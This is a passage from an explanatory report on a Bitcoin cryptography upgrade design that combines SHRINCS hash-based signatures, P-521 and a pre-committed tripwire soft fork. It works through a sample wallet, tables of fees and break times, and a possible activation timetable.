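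The nine had cited the discoveries of 2 December, which came from AI companies, but one reader replied on 5 December that the statement was about quantum computers and that AI was not really the risk under discussion. Quantum computers alone explain the nine's next step even less well, because it includes a larger elliptic curve.

That step was "Design for a Bitcoin cryptography upgrade", which the same nine developers and a tenth posted on 7 December to Delving Bitcoin, a forum for technical proposals. According to CoinLab's *Bitcoin devs propose SHRINCS and P-521 to upgrade signatures* (2026), they cited the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI and wrote that confidence in secp256k1 appeared to be eroding. They also noted that Bitcoin had never removed any of its original cryptographic assumptions.

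The same day, the New York Times reported that the laboratories' undisclosed weakness involved elliptic curves. One of its sources said that only a weaker version appeared to be exposed (Stone, 2026, *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*). The newspaper could not determine how severe the weakness was. As of 8 December, neither laboratory nor any agency had said that the weakness affected secp256k1.

### The design

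The design has four main parts:

1. **A new output type.** As in BIP-360, the ledger stores only the root of a tree of scripts and displays no key.
2. **SHRINCS as the permanent foundation.** One kind of script requires a signature from SHRINCS, the compact hash-based scheme. A variant requires both a SHRINCS signature and one on the elliptic curve P-521.
3. **P-521 alone as an option.** A second kind of script requires only a P-521 signature. It keeps payments small and lets wallets derive addresses from an extended public key, which SHRINCS cannot do.
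4. **A tripwire.** The developers commit in advance to disabling the P-521-only scripts through a later soft fork if thieves are about to be able to steal the coins behind them.

The tripwire idea predates Drake's warning, since Brink's August map of Bitcoin's post-quantum projects listed one. The design combines BIP-360's hidden keys with the planned switch-off from P2TRv2. It also provides an output type that can use SHRINCS. *SHRINCS* had stated in August that safely deploying the scheme would require at least one new output type.

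For the tripwire to work, someone has to judge that theft is imminent, and the network has to adopt another soft fork in time. The advance commitment removes only one source of delay, the argument over whether disabling the scripts would be fair. People who choose the new output know the condition beforehand, and they lose no coins when the scripts are disabled, provided their wallet includes a SHRINCS script.

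### One wallet under the new rules

Suppose Bitcoin has adopted the design, and Erin buys a new hardware wallet. From one seed phrase, the wallet makes a SHRINCS key and a P-521 key. It writes one script for each and hashes them as in BIP-360:

L₁ = H(SHRINCS script)

L₂ = H(P-521 script)

root = H(L₁, L₂)

Erin's address encodes only the root, so someone who reads it cannot learn either public key or tell which kinds of script are behind it.

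A month later, Erin pays for a bicycle. Her wallet reveals a P-521 signature, the hash L₁ and the P-521 script, which contains her public key. A node hashes the script to get L₂, combines it with L₁, compares the result with the root on the ledger and checks the signature. The SHRINCS key stays hidden, and her wallet sends the change to a new address with a new root.

Years later, engineers are close to building a quantum computer that could break P-521. The network adopts the tripwire fork, and from a certain block onwards nodes reject P-521-only spends. Erin does not have to move her coins before a deadline. The next time she pays somebody, her wallet reveals the SHRINCS script and L₂ and signs with SHRINCS, and she pays a higher fee.

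Erin could still lose money in two ways. If she had reused an address, her P-521 key for it would already be public, and a thief could use it until the fork took effect. If her wallet's maker had left out the SHRINCS script to save effort, the tripwire would make her coins unspendable. Nodes cannot prevent that mistake because only the root is public until she spends, so testing for it is up to wallet makers and reviewers.

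Erin also loses some of the convenience of extended public keys. An app that watches her balance could derive new P-521 keys by itself, but it would also need the hash L₁ for each address. Her hardware wallet could supply a batch of these hashes in advance. It could instead use one SHRINCS script for many addresses, but the same hash would then appear in several payments, and other people could link them to her.

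### Why a classical threat changes the choice of curve

Earlier plans kept secp256k1 for everyday use. In a design Nick described, the post-quantum path "sits dormant" until a powerful quantum computer arrives, so users pay for the larger signatures only when they need them. In February, Heilman (2026), who co-wrote BIP-360, proposed pairing Schnorr signatures with SLH-DSA in a similar way.

Heilman had already named an unexpected AI-driven mathematical breakthrough as a particular concern. But he considered a break extremely unlikely within five years and wrote that he was confident in Bitcoin's existing signatures. That confidence makes a dormant backup sufficient, because users could watch quantum hardware improve and would have some chance to switch in time.

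A fast classical method might give no such warning. Each everyday payment reveals a secp256k1 key, and a backup does not help owners who don't know they need to use it. If confidence in the curve is eroding, as the ten developers believe, wallets need something safer for everyday payments too.

They could use SHRINCS for everything, but its signatures are larger and the signer has to keep count of them. The developers offer P-521 as an easier alternative. *Bitcoin developers detail post-quantum upgrade as industry giants pledge support* (Shen, 2026) also describes the curve as an option to ease adoption. P-521 is a long-standing US government standard, so presumably much of exchanges' signing hardware already supports it.

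P-521 has about 2⁵²¹ points, so the best general attack takes about 2²⁶⁰ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for secp256k1. An attacker who finds a shortcut that makes secp256k1 easy to break might therefore still be far from breaking P-521.

How far depends on how quickly the new method slows down as keys get longer. Suppose a method breaks a secp256k1 key in a week on a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second. The table estimates how long the same machine would need for a P-521 key under three assumptions:

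| How the method's running time grows | Time to break P-521 |
|---|---|
| As a fixed power of the number of points, like today's best attack | About 10²³ years |
| With an exponent that grows as the square root of the key length | About 270 million years |
| As the cube of the key length, like Shor's quantum algorithm | About two months |

P-521 is an excellent defence in the first two cases and almost useless in the third. Even in the second case, a much faster method would remove most of the protection. If it broke secp256k1 in one second, it would break P-521 in about a year and a half. P-521 is a good defence against moderate progress in the mathematics but might not withstand a major breakthrough. This is a good reason to make SHRINCS the foundation, since it does not depend on elliptic curves.

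The bottom row also shows why P-521 cannot protect coins from quantum computers. By the usual scaling, Shor's algorithm would need about twice as many logical qubits for P-521 as for secp256k1 and about eight times as many gates. The attack that Babbush and colleagues estimated at 18 to 23 minutes would then take roughly two and a half to three hours. An attacker would find it hard to steal a payment before it confirmed, but would have enough time to break a key that had been on the ledger for a day.

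Another advantage of the larger curve is that secp256k1 would probably be broken first. Thefts from old addresses, or a published attack on the smaller curve, could warn the network to trigger the tripwire for P-521. Coins that people fail to move would serve the same purpose as the test key in Drake's 2018 bounty plan, but at their owners' expense. Slow thefts could still go unnoticed.

### Fees and lost signature counts

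Fewer payments would fit in a block with the new outputs. The figures below are for payments with one input and two outputs under today's block size limit. They assume the standard 132-byte signature and 67-byte public key for P-521, and the sizes in the August draft of SHRINCS.

| Type of payment | Data authorising it (bytes) | Payments per block | Fee compared with Taproot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taproot today | 66 | 6,490 | – |
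| P-521 alone | 238 | 5,080 | 28% higher |
| SHRINCS, everyday signature | 637 | 3,370 | 93% higher |
| SHRINCS and P-521 together | 839 | 2,880 | About 2.3 times |
| SHRINCS after a lost count | 5,866 | 620 | About 10 times |

SHRINCS has slightly lower counts here than in the earlier comparison of signature schemes because these payments also carry a script, a hash and larger outputs. The fee column assumes that the price of block space stays the same. If blocks were full, people would bid against each other for less capacity, and fees could rise more than shown.

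With P-521, an owner can put off most of this extra expense until the tripwire, which makes early migration more attractive. But checking a P-521 signature takes roughly eight times as much computation as checking one on secp256k1, because numbers twice as long take about four times as much work to multiply, and the verifier needs about twice as many multiplications.

A wallet that spends only with P-521 uses none of its one-time SHRINCS keys. But if Erin's hardware wallet breaks and she restores her seed phrase on a new one before the tripwire, the count for the old keys is lost, as with Carol's replacement wallet. Erin will then need the large fallback signatures unless she moves her coins to new keys while P-521 still works.

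Many people would not do that. If half of all spenders after the tripwire needed the fallback, a block could hold only about 1,050 payments. The developers could ease the problem by choosing a smaller fallback, or by having wallets remind owners to move their coins after a repair.

### Coins that people do not move

Coins moved to the new output with a SHRINCS script are no longer part of the dispute over freezing, because their owners keep a safe way to spend them. *Bitcoin's Quantum Upgrade Faces a Bigger Migration Problem* (Smith, 2026) notes that a tripwire is far more contentious for old coins without this protection. The design therefore helps holders who move their coins but does not solve BIP-361's hardest problem.

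Moving the coins also takes block space. A transaction that moves one output from a common SegWit address to the new type uses about 486 of a block's 4 million units. Moving 50 million outputs this way would fill every block for about six weeks, leaving no room for ordinary payments. Combining several outputs in one transaction would save space but also reveal that they belong to the same person.

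Large holders such as exchanges often sign with specialised hardware, and its suppliers can take years to support a new method. The contributor to *In defense of a PQ output type* recalled that Amazon's cloud signing service added secp256k1 only around 2019, ten years after Bitcoin's launch. P-521 may shorten that wait. But if exchanges postponed SHRINCS because P-521 was working well, they might not be ready for the tripwire.

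### Bitcoin's timetable

Taproot gives a rough idea of how long agreement takes. Its numbered proposal appeared in January 2020, and the network activated it in November 2021, 22 months later. Developers had already discussed the idea for two years before that. The table assumes that the December design takes 22 months from the promised drafts, and that BIP-361 activates together with the new output type:

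| Step | Date at Taproot's pace |
|---|---|
| Draft proposals | End of January 2027 |
| New output type becomes active | November 2028 |
| Nodes reject payments to old addresses (Phase A) | December 2031 |
| Old signatures alone no longer move coins (Phase B) | December 2033 |

Only the first date is a commitment. A security upgrade might move faster than Taproot, which offered useful features that few people urgently needed. In August 2010, somebody exploited a bug to create billions of bitcoins. Developers released a fix within hours, and the network adopted it within a day. But Bitcoin then had far fewer users and almost no companies to consult.

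The new design could also take longer than Taproot did. It adds a second elliptic curve, a new output type and a signature scheme whose security proof still needed outside review in November, and it commits the network to a later fork. Reviewers may object to any of these. A smaller first step, such as activating BIP-360 alone, would take less time, but every payment would still reveal a secp256k1 key.

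If a classical break came in 2027, Drake's worst case, Bitcoin would almost certainly not have the new outputs yet, and holders would have to rely on fresh addresses and an emergency fork. If it came in 2030, holders who had moved their coins promptly would probably be safe, but Phase B would still be three years away for coins at old addresses.
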